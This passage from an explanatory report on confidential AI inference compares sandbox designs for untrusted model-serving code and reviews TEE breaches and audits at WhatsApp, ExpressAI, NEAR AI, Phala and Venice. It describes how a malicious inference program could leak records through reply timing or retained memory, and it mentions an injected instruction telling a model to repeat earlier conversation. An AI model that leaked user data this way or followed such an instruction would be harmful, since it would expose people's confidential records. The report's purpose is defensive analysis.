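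A program processes each request once, and then Ryoan resets the program to its state before the data arrived. Restarting the program every time would be too slow. In the tests, a virus scanner took 24 seconds to load its database but only about an eighth of a second to scan an email. Ryoan therefore saves a copy of the loaded program and, after each request, restores only the parts of memory that changed.

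### Continuum and its successor

Edgeless Systems applied the idea to language models in a commercial product called Continuum. In version 1.0, the inference code comes from outside projects such as vLLM and runs in gVisor, a sandbox that handles a program's system calls itself instead of passing them to the underlying operating system. The code can communicate only with the GPU and with a proxy that encrypts whatever leaves the machine. The sandbox runs inside a small operating system that customers can verify through attestation. The company confines the code because attesting and reviewing every version would be impractical when the code changes so often.

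NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the opposite choice, putting the inference software inside the part of the virtual machine that the hardware measures, so somebody has to approve every update.

Edgeless Systems now sells an inference service called Privatemode, and it is unclear whether the service still uses the sandbox. One undated page from the company describes Privatemode as running its inference code in gVisor. According to another, sandboxing and attestation together prevent what the company calls "inside-out leaks". But the company's general account of confidential AI emphasises that the client can verify exactly which model, software and configuration will process a request. The Continuum documentation called something close to this impractical. Edgeless Systems may have replaced the sandbox with this verification, or it may use both. A hospital considering Privatemode should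 ask whether there is a sandbox, because without one it needs to know who has audited the inference code.

### Erebor

Continuum's customers have to trust the operating system inside the virtual machine. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) treats that operating system as a possible attacker as well. The TEE first loads only its start-up firmware and a small monitor, and the hardware measures both. The monitor then scans the operating system for instructions that could undermine the monitor, and starts the system only if it finds none. From then on, the operating system has to call the monitor to carry out those sensitive operations.

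The lab's program runs in a sandbox that the monitor controls. After the record arrives, the monitor kills the program if it makes any system call other than the one it uses to exchange data with the monitor. Different customers' sandboxes can share one copy of the weights, but only to read them. If the program could still write to this shared memory, it could leave the patient's record there for another program to collect. Sharing also saves memory. Eight sandboxes with a 4-gigabyte model needed about 8 gigabytes instead of 36.

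### Petridish

Sharing the weights saves memory, but GPUs also depend on batching, or processing many customers' requests together. Li, Gim and Zhong (2024) point out in *Confidential Prompting* that giving each customer a separate copy of the model prevents batching across customers and soon fills the GPU's memory. A model with 13 billion weights takes up about 26 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold only three copies.

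The Petridish system splits the work between two kinds of process. Each customer has a private process that reads the prompt and keeps the intermediate results. A shared service process then generates the answers for all customers in batches. To produce each token, the model computes weighted averages over the earlier tokens. The private process computes the averages over the prompt, and the service process computes the averages over the answer so far and combines the two. Each combined average can be calculated exactly from the two parts' averages and total weights, so the split doesn't change the answer.

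However, the service process sees the answer. Li and colleagues argue that this reveals little about the prompt, and cite tests in which known attacks recovered few prompts from real answers. That may be enough for a customer who wants to hide a carefully written prompt, but a summary of a patient's record contains the diagnosis, so the hospital would depend on Petridish's trusted operating system to stop the service process from sending the summary elsewhere.

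### Tyche

In Ghosn, Qian and colleagues' *Tyche* (2025), the hospital itself confines the lab's program. A small monitor divides the machine into isolated areas. The hospital runs its own virtual machine in one area and creates a second area inside it for the lab's program. The hospital's virtual machine can't read the inner area's private memory. The lab verifies this through attestation before sending its encrypted weights, which are readable only inside the inner area.

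The lab's program can't access files or a network. It can exchange data only with the hospital's virtual machine, through a shared region of memory. The hospital's machine decrypts the record, passes it to the program, collects the summary and encrypts it. Neither organization has to trust the other with its secrets, the lab's weights and the hospital's record.

Tyche runs on ordinary processors without TEE hardware. Its current version doesn't defend against someone who can read the memory chips directly, so it offers less protection from the cloud company than a TEE that encrypts its memory.

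### How the designs compare

In every design, the hospital has to trust the hardware and whoever keeps the machine. The table lists what else it has to trust.

| Design | Software the hospital has to trust | What the design confines | How the weights or other secrets stay hidden | Measured effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoan | The sandbox | Each company's program | Each company's secrets carry a label that only its own programs can remove | 27 to 419% slower |
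| Continuum 1.0 | The operating system, gVisor and the proxy | The inference code | The TEE encrypts them in memory | No figure given |
| Erebor | The monitor and the start-up firmware | The lab's program and the operating system | The TEE encrypts them in memory, and customers receive only answers | 4.5 to 13.2% slower |
| Petridish | The operating system and a program that controls the processes | The private processes and the service process | The private processes can't send them out over the network | Latency five times better than with a separate protected copy for each customer |
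| Tyche | The monitor and the hospital's own virtual machine | The lab's program | Only the inner area holds them in readable form | About 2% slower |

The speeds are not directly comparable. Ryoan's worst result came from a test with 20,000 tiny health-prediction requests, where the fixed work around each request exceeded the work of making the prediction. Ryoan slowed image recognition by only 27%. The Ryoan team used a laptop and had to emulate parts of SGX that Intel had not yet released. The Petridish figure compares its speed with that of another secure design, which it outperformed, rather than with an unprotected service.

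Erebor and Tyche ran their language models on ordinary processors, without GPUs. Llama-2-7B slowed down the most of Erebor's five test programs, by about 13%. Erebor's prototype used a stand-in for the encrypted connection to the customer, so this figure excludes any slowdown from that connection. These results suggest that the slowdown from confinement is acceptable for small models, but they provide little evidence about a large model spread over several GPUs.

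### Records that stay in memory

Cutting off the network doesn't stop a program from keeping data. If one copy of the lab's program serves many customers, it could hold the patient's record in memory until someone working with the lab sends a request, then include the record in its answer. The proxy would encrypt the answer for that person as it would for any other customer, and the program would never have used the disk or contacted a forbidden address.

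Edgeless Systems lists limits on the Continuum sandbox's use of unprotected memory, the disk and the network, but none of them would prevent this. Ryoan prevents it by resetting the program after each request. Erebor erases the sandbox's memory at the end of each customer's session. In Tyche, each hospital can create its own area for the lab's program, and the monitor clears the memory before returning it to the cloud company.

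The more requests a program handles between resets, the more it can collect. Hunt and colleagues describe an email filter that processes several messages before a reset. It could find a password in one message and reveal it gradually through the timing of its later replies. A hospital that sends hundreds of records in one session would give the lab's program the same opportunity.

Resets also limit caching. If every request starts with the same long set of instructions, the model has to read them again each time.

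### The size and timing of replies

A covert channel is a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it. Even if the lab's program can't contact the lab, a malicious program could vary the timing or length of its encrypted replies according to what it finds in the record, and an observer can see both as the replies leave the TEE. In Erebor, untrusted software inside the virtual machine relays the encrypted packets, so a lab that ran this software could watch them without help from the cloud company.

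Padding limits what the length of a reply can reveal about confidential data. Ryoan makes the length of a reply depend only on the length of the request, and Erebor pads replies to fixed lengths.

Timing is harder to hide. To remove all information from it, the proxy would have to delay every reply for as long as the slowest one could take. As a compromise, it could release replies only at certain times. If it releases each reply in one of *k* time slots, the choice of slot can carry only a limited amount of information:

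bits per reply ≤ log₂(*k*)

The limit is zero bits with one slot and three bits with eight. Doubling the number of slots adds only one bit, so a service can keep the limit low without long delays. For example, 64 slots spaced half a second apart would cover replies that take up to 32 seconds. Each reply would wait at most an extra half second, and its timing could carry at most six bits.

A nine-digit patient number contains about 30 bits, so the program would need at least five such replies to send it. If the sandbox resets the program after each request, the program can't keep the number between replies, but it could send more of it if the hospital submitted the same number again. Hunt and colleagues note that a program with access to random numbers could pick a different part of the input each time and eventually reveal all of it if the input came back often enough.

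A low limit doesn't make a leak harmless, because a single bit can reveal whether a patient has a particular disease. The limit also applies separately to each message that an observer can time. Many chatbots send their answers piece by piece as the model generates them. If an answer is sent in 300 pieces, and each piece can go out in either of two slots, the total limit is 300 bits. A hospital that wants a low limit should therefore wait for the complete answer.

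Neither Ryoan nor Erebor enforces time slots. Hunt and colleagues left fixed processing times to future work and noted that a sandbox can't easily control its timing without the untrusted operating system's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues mentioned fixed output intervals as a possible addition.

Even strict time slots would address only leaks through the replies. Programs on the same processor share caches and other parts, so one program can affect how quickly another runs. A malicious program inside the sandbox could use this to signal to a program outside it. Ryoan and Erebor leave such channels out of scope, and Ghosn and colleagues suggest that separating the processor cores could reduce them in Tyche.

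### IOValve

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) considers these channels intractable as long as the confined code shares a processor with the software outside, and it criticizes both Erebor and Continuum for this. Its design moves the boundary to the edge of the machine.

The untrusted software gets an entire physical server. The server's only connection to the outside is a programmable network device, which is effectively a separate computer with its own processor and memory. The data owner supplies the device's software and checks it through attestation. The device sends encrypted packets of equal size at fixed intervals and fills them with dummy data when the server has nothing to send, so someone watching the network sees the same stream regardless of what the server is doing.

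The team claims that this eliminates timing channels over the network. To test this, they tried to disturb the traffic from inside the server by loading its memory as heavily as possible. With an ordinary network connection, the average time for a small transfer rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, which an observer could easily detect. With IOValve, it rose from 7.04 to 7.09. When they instead loaded the connection between the server and the network device, the time rose by 20% without IOValve and by less than 1% with it. The team identified no other parts shared by the server and the device. The results support the claim but can't rule out an unknown channel.

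Fine-tuning Llama 3 models took 2.1 to 4.1% longer with IOValve. When prompts were processed in batches, IOValve reduced the highest output rate by 1.4%, and it reduced the rate at some other batch sizes by up to 8.5%. It also slowed large network transfers by 17 to 39%, but this mattered little because the GPUs spent most of their time calculating. The test used two servers, each with one older GPU, and faster GPUs might spend more time waiting for the network.

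Lee and colleagues say that IOValve is less suitable for chatbots because the lengths of prompts and answers are hard to predict, so the device would have to send a lot of padding. It would suit a hospital that summarises a day's records overnight better than one whose doctors ask questions and wait for answers. The hospital would also need whole servers to itself.

IOValve's design protects against the cloud company's software, outside hackers and most employees, but a hospital that uses it must still trust that the company is honest and that its hardware and buildings are secure.

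### Flaws in the sandbox

A flaw in the sandbox could let the record out, and a dishonest lab would be well placed to exploit one because it chooses the program that runs inside. The risk grows with the number of things the program is allowed to do. For example, Continuum has to let the inference code send commands to the GPU, so a mistake in how the sandbox handles those commands could let the program leak the record.

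The research prototypes also have gaps. Erebor's design uses two processor features to stop the operating system from jumping into the middle of the monitor's code, but the prototype omits one because Linux did not support it for its kernel. The core of Tyche's monitor is written in a form of Rust that prevents common memory errors, and it is tested automatically with random input. This should catch many mistakes, but it does not prove that the monitor isolates every area correctly.

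If the lab writes the sandbox and nobody checks its work, the lab has the same four powers as before, though over a smaller program. The hospital gains more if an independent organisation is responsible for the sandbox.

### Confinement or inspection

A sandbox gives the auditor much less code to read. Erebor's monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines and Tyche's has about 10,000, while the software that serves a large model includes an operating system, GPU drivers and machine-learning libraries. The auditor also doesn't have to repeat the audit whenever the lab changes its program, although the sandbox will need updates too.

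Confinement also helps against a dishonest lab that hides a leak from the auditor, because the auditor no longer has to find the leak. The auditor checks the sandbox for mistakes instead, and if an independent organisation wrote the sandbox, nobody had a reason to hide a mistake in it.

In return, the lab loses some freedom in how it runs the service. An auditor who can read the code may be able to confirm that shared caches and batches don't mix customers' data. If the code is secret, the sandbox has to keep customers separate in case the code leaks data between them, which makes caching and batching harder. Petridish recovers much of the benefit of batching, but only by giving the shared process access to the answers. A model that uses outside tools also needs a permitted way to send data out, which a malicious program could misuse.

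Debugging also becomes harder, because the lab's program could hide patient data in the logs and crash reports that engineers rely on. Even an error count could encode patient data, because the program sets the number. Without these outputs, the lab would have to reproduce each fault with invented records and might not learn about a fault until a customer complained.

These restrictions are a small burden for a hospital that sends records in batches and needs no outside tools, so confinement is probably the better choice there if the lab won't open its code. They would be a much larger burden for a busy chatbot that shares its GPUs among thousands of customers, so a lab running one has more reason to let auditors read its code. A lab could also combine the two methods by opening the small part of its software that handles caching and batching, where customers' data comes together, and keeping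 the rest secret inside a sandbox.

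## Breaches and audits of attested services

Several companies now sell AI services whose attestation customers can check before sending any data. Paid auditors, volunteers and intruders have all tested these services. In the cases reported so far, the faults were in the software and settings around the hardware, and nobody had to defeat the hardware itself. These faults left customers relying on parties that attestation was supposed to free them from trusting.

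### WhatsApp's message summaries

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them. But a model that summarises a conversation has to read it, and the model runs on Meta's servers. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which runs the model inside TEEs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and published the results in April 2026. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones that could have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees.

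Some of the issues concerned unmeasured data: the system read certain configuration files after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have changed a setting to make the system load extra code, such as code that copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still have matched. Meta now restricts what these settings may contain and rejects dangerous ones.

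The measurement also left out the start-up tables that describe the machine's hardware, the same gap the Ritual essay describes on Google's cloud. A malicious hypervisor could have used false tables to read messages or keys from the TEE's memory. Meta wrote its own start-up software to verify the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

Another issue was that the WhatsApp client trusted AMD's firmware to report its own version. The client was supposed to refuse machines that lacked AMD's security fixes for the firmware. Researchers have extracted keys from older versions, and an attacker running one of those could have reported a newer version to pass the check. The client now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD.

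The attestation also wasn't tied to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into one TEE could have kept its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta now includes a random value from the client in each attestation, so an old one no longer works.

Without these fixes, a WhatsApp user whose phone accepted a valid attestation would still have had to trust Meta's staff not to misuse the configuration files, and to trust whoever controlled the hypervisor. Before the launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were of low or informational severity, for reasons given in the audit report. Outsiders still can't fully reproduce the software image that runs in the TEE, so they have to trust Meta and its auditors for part of the system.

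The audit didn't find every vulnerability. In July, SC Media listed Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the systems affected by the diversion attack that Sardar's team had described. Meta's random value stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation, but in a diversion attack the attestation is new and comes from a genuine server.

### Clients that skip the check

ExpressAI is a chat service from the VPN company ExpressVPN that runs models in TEEs on AMD processors. ExpressVPN hired the Berlin security firm Cure53 to test it in March 2026. Five testers with access to the source code spent a total of 22 days testing it. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 findings, three of them of high severity.

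The most serious finding was that the client marked the measurement in the attestation as trusted without comparing it with anything, and never verified the chip maker's signature. Anyone with access to ExpressVPN's servers could have run any software, with or without a TEE, and the client would have accepted it as verified. Users would have had to trust ExpressVPN as much as they trust the provider of an ordinary chat service.

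ExpressVPN said the omission of the check was left over from development, and fixed it during the test. The testers used a staging version, so the finding doesn't show that real users were exposed. But the service would have worked normally without the check, so users would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The client also runs in a web page, so even the corrected check protects users only as long as ExpressVPN's server sends them the corrected page.

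Another high-severity flaw let an ordinary user alter the records that ExpressVPN's system used to reach each TEE. Heiderich and colleagues expected this to interrupt the service rather than expose conversations, because a false key should fail the attestation check. That holds only if the check works, so the two flaws would have been more dangerous together.

Other services have similar gaps. In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based AI inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases the attestation check passed even though the service was running a model the customer had not approved, or nobody had checked the settings that control how the model writes its answer. These failures mainly threaten the quality of the hospital's summary.

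Kang and colleagues also found cases with no evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same inference. In such cases, a service could borrow a genuine GPU's attestation, as the TEE.fail researchers did, and process the hospital's record on an unprotected chip.

Trail of Bits predicted that other services would probably repeat the mistakes it found at WhatsApp. The recurring failures in Kang's audit suggest it was right, at least about the general problem of checks that cover less than customers assume.

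### The intruder in NEAR AI's server

A client can complete every check correctly and still send the record to flawed software. NEAR AI runs open models inside TEEs and publishes the code and settings it uses. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder broke into one of its inference servers in November 2026 by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models, and could then run code on the server. On November 8, the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode.

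The TEE kept out the host machine's software, as designed, but SGLang ran inside the TEE and handled readable prompts. The intruder's code could therefore read them too. Measurements normally describe software as it starts, so a customer who checked the attestation that day would probably have seen the expected values.

NEAR AI's report attributes the breach to SGLang, but Miller also traced it to two mistakes by NEAR AI. The intruder used an SGLang administrative function that is meant to be protected by a password, and NEAR AI had not set one. The second mistake was a bug in NEAR AI's proxy that let a request from outside reach that function.

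Customers were therefore relying on SGLang's developers and on the NEAR AI engineers who configured it. The published settings showed that no password was set. An attestation matching those settings would have confirmed that the server ran the approved configuration, including this weakness.

The intruder moved from the inference server to other parts of NEAR AI's infrastructure and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEE. NEAR AI could identify and contact those agents' owners, but for the confidential requests it reported only what the intruder could have seen.

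Some people may not know whether the breach affected them. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI told users it had not contacted that they did not need to do anything. The company did not say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day. In October the browser company Brave had announced that its Leo assistant used NEAR AI's TEEs for some chats, so some Leo users may have relied on NEAR AI without having heard of it. It is not publicly known whether any of those chats passed through the affected server.

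### Phala's two breaches

Phala rents out protected virtual machines and sells AI inference inside TEEs. It had two breaches in 2026, and in both the weakness was in the systems around the TEE.

The June breach affected the virtual machines that Phala rents to customers. Customers can add a start-up script to their machine, which runs inside the TEE with access to their decrypted secrets. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that a few functions in its management interface changed a machine without checking that the requester owned it. An intruder used this flaw to replace the start-up scripts on about 100 machines with a script that copied the customers' secrets to an outside server.

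Phala reports that the hardware and the chain of attestation were unaffected. But its customers had relied on the management interface to keep strangers from deciding what ran inside the TEE. The bug didn't affect machines that used Phala's blockchain-based key management, because changes to those machines were handled differently.

An AI coding assistant had helped write the faulty function, and neither Phala's tests nor its code review caught the missing ownership check. The intruder worked slowly to avoid attention. More than 16 hours after the first unauthorised change, a customer reported something odd, and Phala fixed the bug an hour later. It restored the original scripts, but the intruder already had the secrets.

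Limits on outgoing traffic would have reduced the leak even with the malicious script running, and Phala plans to add them in the longer term. ExpressVPN decided against a similar measure for its virtual machines after Cure53 rated the lack of one as a low-severity weakness. Both services had done more to keep outsiders from looking into their TEEs than to stop data from leaving them.

The November breach, one of the thefts that Dragos uncovered with its planted secrets, exposed AI prompts. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attack also depended on a break-in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Kang notes that the intruder could read inference requests even though the hardware worked as designed, which Miller explains by saying that "a TEE only helps if it's used".

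Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier warned Phala about similar problems, in which its live traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. Customers were relying on Phala's staff to switch the protection on and to secure a dashboard that most customers had probably never heard of.

Most of Phala's inference traffic came through OpenRouter, which sent it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day until November 11 and nothing afterwards. Miller reports that Phala was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter had not named them by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. A customer who reaches a TEE through an aggregator's ordinary interface may never see its attestation, and then has to rely on the aggregator to check it.

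### The key for Venice's answers

Venice sells access to AI models and offers end-to-end encryption for some of them. Its customers' requests pass through Venice's servers on the way to a TEE that Phala operates. The customer's software encrypts each prompt with a key from the TEE's attestation, so Venice can't read it. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar describes how the first TEE decrypts the prompt and forwards it to another machine after checking that machine's attestation.

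The answer must also be encrypted, with a key that belongs to the customer. The customer's software sends this key unencrypted, alongside the encrypted prompt. In November 2026 a security researcher known as KTibow pointed out that Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request. A dishonest Venice employee, or an intruder on its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answer.

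For the hospital, this would expose the summary of the patient's record. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could add an instruction telling the model to repeat the earlier conversation, which would expose the prompts as well. Customers had to trust Venice not to do this, although the encryption was meant to make such trust unnecessary. KTibow did not report that any data had been stolen.

Two of the four volunteer reviews that missed this flaw were by Bednar, who also wrote one of the programs that customers use to encrypt their requests to Venice. The reviews dated back to March and all examined the same code. Bednar's published audit shows that the reviewing was not superficial, because it lists several other gaps:

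- The TEE that first decrypts the prompt runs a development version of Phala's dstack toolkit. It also assembles its own code as it starts, so the attestation doesn't identify the exact program.
- Somebody may have installed a key for remote administration, and the attestation doesn't show whether anyone has.
- The logging settings could expose fragments of failed requests.
- On Venice's route, the system records the result of checking the next machine but doesn't stop the request if the check fails.
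- The attestation doesn't cover the serving software or the model's weights.

Bednar still concluded that the service gives customers much more evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to log. That seems fair, but much of the evidence concerns how the prompt reaches the model, while the flaw KTibow found was in how the answer came back.

### Who found the faults

The table shows who discovered each problem, along with the link that failed.

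| Service | Which link failed | Whom customers relied on without knowing it | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The measurement left out settings and hardware tables, and the client accepted old attestations | Meta's staff and whoever controlled the hypervisor | Trail of Bits, before the launch |
| ExpressAI, staging version | The client accepted any measurement | ExpressVPN | Cure53, during a paid test |
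| NEAR AI | The attested software had a flaw and no administrative password | SGLang's developers and NEAR AI's engineers | NEAR AI, after an intruder had used it |
| Phala, June | The management interface let strangers change what ran in the TEE | The developers of Phala's management interface | A customer, during the attack |
| Phala, November | The server ran in a bypass mode | Phala's staff | Dragos, after an intruder had used it |
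| Venice | The key for the answer travelled outside the encryption | Venice | KTibow, a volunteer |

The paid auditors found problems before anyone is known to have exploited them, partly because Meta and ExpressVPN asked for tests early, when ExpressVPN was still finishing its client. Paid auditors also had advantages that volunteers lack. Cure53 received the source code and the cloud account settings, could contact the developers directly, and later checked the fixes. Of the 19 findings, ExpressVPN fixed 13 and chose not to fix four, and the other two were false alarms.

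The smaller services that specialise in private inference have been audited much less. The one professional audit that Miller found, by the security firm zkSecurity, covered only the dstack toolkit. NEAR AI's missing password and Phala's monitoring dashboard were outside its scope because they were part of how each company ran its own service.

Volunteers fill part of the gap. Miller runs a public dashboard that tests about twenty confidential inference providers every day and compares what their attestations prove with what the companies claim. Volunteers usually collect a service's attestation and look for ways the host could change what runs without the change appearing in the attestation. This suits a customer worried about a dishonest operator, and it would have caught the unmeasured settings at WhatsApp. It is less likely to catch an ordinary bug in approved software, like the one the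 intruder at NEAR AI exploited.

### Open to inspection, but not inspected well enough

One conclusion these cases support is that publishing code works, because outsiders noticed real faults that the companies had missed. teemoon, the app company that reviewed NEAR AI's software images, noted in August that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those functions and requests from outside. Because the settings were public, Miller could also establish after the breach that NEAR AI had never set the password. Customers would otherwise have had only the company's own report, which does not mention this.

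The other conclusion is that being open to inspection did little for the customers whose prompts were exposed, because the companies had not removed dangers that someone had partly identified in time. NEAR AI still had no password in November, about three months after teemoon recorded the problem. Phala was running a server in a bypass mode after Phillips had reported a very similar problem.

Public information can also help attackers. The intruder who broke into Phala's machines in June needed their identification numbers and found some of them in public sources such as attestation data. Phala points out that knowing a number was never supposed to let anyone change a machine, so the fault was in the missing check. Still, publishing the numbers made it easier to attack many customers at once. Attackers can also read public serving code as easily as auditors can, and they need to find only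 one usable flaw.

The three providers that OpenRouter removed are too few to support much of a conclusion about whether breaches are especially common at TEE providers. One of the three was apparently Phala, a TEE provider, while Miller estimates that TEE providers together carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. Comparing by traffic makes this look more surprising than it is, because a list of breached companies counts small and large providers equally.

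Ordinary services have failed too, and outsiders usually have less to examine. According to Kang, the software company Notion disclosed that Fireworks AI, an inference provider, had kept data despite a contract promising zero data retention. Customers could not have discovered this by reading attestations or code, as they could have discovered NEAR AI's missing password. *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026) reports that not every provider involved in the Dragos findings published a statement.

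Publishing the code seems worth the risk, but a hospital shouldn't treat publication as a substitute for an audit. NEAR AI and Phala lacked anyone whose job was to examine the whole running service, and they had no obligation to act on what outsiders reported. A hospital can ask for both in its contract. The audit should cover the proxy, the management interface, the monitoring systems and the live settings as well as the program inside the TEE, and the provider should have a deadline for answering each finding.

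## When one company is both model owner and service provider

Google trains the Gemini models, writes the software that serves them and owns the data centres where they run. For a hospital using this service, the model owner and the service provider are the same company.

A TEE reduces the number of companies that can easily read confidential data when the cloud company is separate from the model owner. When one firm has both roles, keeping out the service provider achieves little unless something also keeps out the model owner. The TEE still protects against an intruder on the host machine or an employee with no say over the code, but someone outside the firm has to check that the code doesn't leak the data.

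The firm could also get at the data through attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop, because it has both the physical access and the control of the software that they require. A lab that rents its machines would need the cloud company's help to carry out these attacks.

Even after an outside check, the hospital relies on several parties:

| Party | How it could fail the hospital | What limits the risk |
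|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A flaw in the chip, or a stolen signing key | Researchers who attack the chips and publish the results |
| Auditors | They miss a leak in the code | Published code that others can also read |
| Log operator | It shows the hospital a different list of approved software from everyone else's | Independent witnesses |
| Author of the client software | An update skips the attestation check | A fixed, audited version of the client |
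| The firm, as keeper of the machines | It attacks its own hardware, or lets someone else do so | The risk of getting caught, mostly by its own staff |

Auditors and log operators never handle the record, but if they fail, a leak that the firm put in the code could go unnoticed. One firm may also hold several of these roles. Google, for example, designs the chips that run its models and writes the software on its phones, which leaves fewer outsiders to rely on.

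### Google's Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute handles AI requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the technical brief for the first release, describes the route of a request:

1. The phone exchanges its credentials for an anonymous token, so the request doesn't carry the user's identity.
2. A relay that another company operates hides the phone's network address.
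3. The phone checks the attestation of a front-end server, which runs in a TEE on an AMD processor, and opens an encrypted connection to it.
4. The front-end server passes the request to other servers over encrypted connections, after they have passed attestation too.
5. Gemini runs on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Nobody can log in to these machines, and Google calls their protection comparable to that of a typical TEE.
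6. The system discards the user's data when the session ends.

The phone checks only the first server. Trust in each later server depends on the one before it, and Google's internal systems determine which servers qualify by comparing their attestations with reference values that Google keeps. By default, logs, monitoring data and crash dumps can't leave the protected area, but Google also writes the rules that enforce this.

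Google publishes a hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handles any traffic. The hashes alone don't show what the programs do, but in the first release Google let outside auditors examine the programs and source code. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later, and to extend its bug bounty to the service.

NCC Group, the consultancy that had reviewed Amazon's Nitro, examined the system between April and September 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC Group found that, under certain conditions, the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once that their traffic obscures any one person's. That is plausible for a busy service, but presumably less so for a feature with few users.

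In September 2026, Google published an updated brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software, and the results of an independent audit. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. Although Google would still operate the machines, this could remove much of the need to trust its internal checks if the record covers every program that handles a request and outsiders can study the programs themselves.

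### Meta's Private Processing and OpenAI's Private Inference

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp relies on hardware signatures from AMD and NVIDIA. Outsiders can read Trail of Bits' published audit, but they can't fully reproduce the software image, and Meta writes the WhatsApp app that checks the attestation.

WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption protects messages without anyone having to trust a server. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that services like those of Apple, Google and Meta can't offer such a guarantee, because users still have to trust the hardware maker, the companies that run the network relays, and the systems that monitor for abuse. A user who asks for a summary of their messages has to trust these extra parties to get a feature that the encryption would otherwise rule out.

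OpenAI's service is the newest of the three and the only one aimed at businesses such as the hospital. OpenAI introduced it at its developer conference on September 29, 2026, and on November 25 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's product page describes the service as combining confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs. It is at the alpha stage and has no published price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI is still building up the protected computing capacity for a wider release and has given no date for that release.

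Prompts and answers are supposed to stay encrypted outside what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments. Attestation should let a customer confirm which software is running, but neither report mentions published source code, a transparency log or an outside audit. Without some equivalent, a hospital in the test would still have to trust OpenAI about what the software does. OpenAI also rents much of its computing capacity, so a cloud company may physically control some of the machines. The hospital would then have to trust that company too, but OpenAI alone could not easily tamper with the hardware.

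### Apple's models and Google's machines

Apple's arrangement with Google divides the roles again. In June 2026 Apple announced that it had used the technologies behind Gemini to build the next generation of its own models. Some run on the user's device and others on Apple's servers. The most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tool use, runs in Google's cloud as part of Private Cloud Compute.

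Apple is therefore probably best described as the model owner, with Google as a supplier of the model's underlying technology and the service provider for part of the work. Supplying the Gemini technology does not by itself give Google access to prompts, because Apple controls the serving code.

Because Google keeps the machines, Apple also took precautions against the host. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect all the software from the firmware to the host's operating system, instead of relying on the TEE to make the host harmless. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes an open-source host stack that Google and Apple built for this purpose. Apple also restarts the shared inference software after a short time, which limits what that software can accumulate, and keeps the decryption keys in a separate protected virtual machine that receives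 no outside input.

This division gives each company less power than Google has over its own service. To read prompts secretly, Apple would have to approve software that leaks them, and it has promised to publish every program. Google would have to attack the hardware or the host, and Apple keeps a ledger of the machines. Neither safeguard is perfect, and Apple was still phasing in the protections during the summer preview, but a second large company has a commercial reason to notice if something goes wrong.

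| Service | What is public | What an outsider can check | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Private AI Compute | Technical briefs, a record of server software and audit results | Whether Google has listed a program, and what the auditors found | That the listed programs contain the data, and that Google doesn't attack its own machines |
| Meta's Private Processing | A detailed outside audit | Which faults the auditors found and which ones Meta fixed | That the parts outsiders can't reproduce are safe, and that Meta doesn't attack its own machines |
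| OpenAI's Private Inference | A product description | For customers in the test, presumably the attestation | That the attested software contains the data |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud | The host software's source, with all of Apple's compiled programs to follow | What the published programs do, using Apple's research tools | That Google doesn't attack its machines, and that no harmful release runs before outsiders inspect it |

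### Stored memory

Containment as defined so far forbids saving data, but an assistant must save some data to remember earlier conversations. Until September 2026, Private AI Compute erased all context after each task, and Google's first brief counted this as protection because an attacker could not reach past data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that works across a user's devices.

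Each user gets a separate encrypted database, and only the user's devices hold the keys. When the model needs the memory, the device opens an encrypted connection to a TEE. Software in the TEE decrypts the data, processes the request, adds any new context and encrypts the database again. Pogorelec notes that Google's examples, such as starting a task on smart glasses and resuming it on a laptop, show what the design could do and are not yet products.

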